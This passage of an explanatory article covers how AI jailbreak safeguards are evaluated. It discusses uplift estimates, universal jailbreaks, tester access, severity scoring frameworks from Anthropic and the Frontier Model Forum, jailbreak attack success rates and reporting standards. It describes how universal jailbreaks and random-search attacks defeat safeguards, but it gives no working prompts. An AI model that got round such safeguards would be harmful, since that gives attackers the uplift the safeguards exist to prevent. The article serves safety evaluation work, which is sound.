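The user makes the same progress, but later, and some people will have given up by then. The assistant's contribution to the risk, called its uplift, is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all. (As printed, the formula for the risk with no assistant uses the success curve for an assistant without safeguards, which must be a mistake.)

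Suppose, using invented numbers, that people make 100 attempts a year, and each attempt needs 100 answers from the assistant, collected at five a day. An attempt that gets all 100 answers has a 10% chance of success, and any other attempt fails. If 40% of people persist for the 20 days this takes, an assistant without safeguards leads to 100 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 4 successes a year.

Suppose safeguards add 40 days of work, and only 4% of people persist for 60 days. The expected number of successes falls to 0.4. But if a universal jailbreak takes two days to find and then works on everything, an attempt takes only 22 days. If 38% of people persist that long, the expected number is 3.8, almost as high as without safeguards. A universal jailbreak is much worse than a series of single successes because the attacker has to find it only once.

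Clymer and colleagues also simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because attempts to cause harm take a long time, so a developer who responded within one month would be fast enough. The parameters were only illustrative. The argument doesn't hold if a user can cause serious harm within days or with a handful of requests, and they leave that problem open.

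Clymer and colleagues also claim in their safety case that the main evaluation gives a lower bound on how effective the safeguards are. An attack by itself gives only an upper bound, so the claim depends on the assumption that testers are on average more competent than individual novices and have at least the same resources and information. This is plausible for any one novice, but much less certain for thousands of novices who can also use whatever skilled strangers post online. The safety case therefore includes continued testing throughout deployment, by testers who are free to search the internet and buy jailbreaks as a real attacker would.

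### Why testers get more access than attackers

An outside test may last days or weeks, while attackers can keep working for as long as the model is available. Extra access helps a small group of testers make up for having less time and fewer people. For example, seeing a classifier's verdict immediately can save them hours of guessing why a prompt failed.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that testers know at least as much about the safeguards as attackers will. If a company plans to publish a description of its defences at launch, testers should have it beforehand. Testers should also be motivated, so they shouldn't own shares in the company or gain from the model's release. The AI Security Institute argues that repeated evaluations allow governments to track capabilities and safeguards over time and revise their response.

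The Institute often broke the GPT-5.6 safeguards within hours, but an outsider might need much longer. A developer could estimate the difference by giving a second team of similar skill only an ordinary account, then publishing how long each team took. The difference would show how much protection comes from keeping information away from attackers, and a leak could remove that protection.

### How severe is a jailbreak?

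A count of successful jailbreaks gives equal weight to one that yields a mildly improper answer and one that unlocks everything. After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks. In November the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar framework for use across companies. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on the ratings before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

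The framework gives a jailbreak four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope describe its severity, and the two ease scores describe how likely someone is to use it.

| Score | What earns a 0 | What earns a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
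| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, elevated access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

A universal jailbreak that testers found on an account exempt from bans could therefore score 3 for capability gain and scope but 0 for ease of discovery. Separate scores distinguish how weak the safeguard is from how hard the weakness is to find. But the final rating adds the scores together, so it can be lower just because the jailbreak is hard to find. If someone then posts the prompt online, the discovery score goes from 0 to 3 without any change to the model. Anthropic's draft has the same problem, since it gives a 0 for discoverability to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Readers therefore need to see all four scores, and they need a new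 rating after any leak.

Both scales measure capability gain relative to what attackers can already do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find the flaw before anyone else could, it would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain because every scanner detects the flaw. Under Anthropic's draft, that score ends the assessment.

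By that rule, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would probably have received the lowest rating, if weaker models really could find the same holes. The rule is sensible because withdrawing a model does little to stop attackers who can get the same help elsewhere, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in it. The draft also lets reviewers raise the final level, for example when a weakness will take a long time to fix, but not lower it.

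### Why robustness figures are hard to compare

Rando and colleagues argue that robustness is harder to define, achieve and measure for language models than for image classifiers. There is no limit on what a jailbreaker may write, and no exact definition of success. An image classifier fails when it gives the wrong label, but whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement. For example, a model asked to repeat a harmful text will produce harmful text, but the attacker already had it.

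The lack of a definition also makes defences harder to build. Developers of image classifiers could search automatically for strong attacks and train against them, but people still find many of the best attacks on language models by hand. Rando and colleagues acknowledge the opposite view, that jailbreaks may be simpler in principle because the model only has to avoid certain behaviour, whatever the context. Others think several imperfect defences together may provide enough security in practice.

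Judging also adds errors. People without expertise can't reliably tell whether instructions for a bomb would work, and judge models do worse than people. A defence that used the test's judge model as its output filter would get a perfect score but still let through any harmful answer the judge failed to recognise. Closed models also change without notice, so two tests a few months apart may have tested different models.

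Rando and colleagues advise researchers who want to advance the science to choose narrow, exactly defined problems. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) do this in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. They allow attackers white-box access and a single message, and reject prompts containing word sequences that are too improbable. They measure improbability by counting how often pairs of tokens occur in a trillion tokens of ordinary text, and set the limit so that 99.9% of natural text passes. They also count the computing operations each attack uses.

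Across ten open models, a random-search attack succeeded on 89% of requests without the limit on improbable text, and on 82% after the researchers adapted it to the limit. PAIR, which already writes fluent prompts, averaged 13% with or without the limit. The comparison is informative because the attacks faced the same limit and the researchers measured each attack's use of resources in the same way. It is less informative about live chatbots, where attackers can hold long conversations and the provider may add classifiers and bans.

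### What a usable test report states

Some publishers now give the number of attempts along with the success rate. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI risks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

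The 2.3% success rate depends heavily on the number of attacks allowed, which was 15. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, the rate would rise to about 21% within 150 attacks. The attempts are unlikely to be independent, so only a longer test would give the actual rate.

For a jailbreak test, a reader needs to know:

- Access: whether the testers used the live system, an exact copy or a surrogate, which version it was, and what came back from each query.
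- Knowledge: what the testers knew about the safeguards, such as the written policy, the classifiers' design or the system prompt.
- Budget: the queries, computing power, money and working hours for each request, including the cost of attacks that failed.
- Attempts: how many times the testers could submit a finished prompt, and whether one success was enough.
- Judge: who or what decided that an answer was harmful, how often people checked those decisions, and how often they disagreed.
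- Omissions: which defences the test left out, such as bans, identity checks, monitoring and patching, with separate results for any that the developer tested another way.

In its guidance, the AI Security Institute also says that developers should plan regular reassessments and should state at the outset which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop. Otherwise a company can decide after a bad result that the successful attacker was never one it had to worry about.
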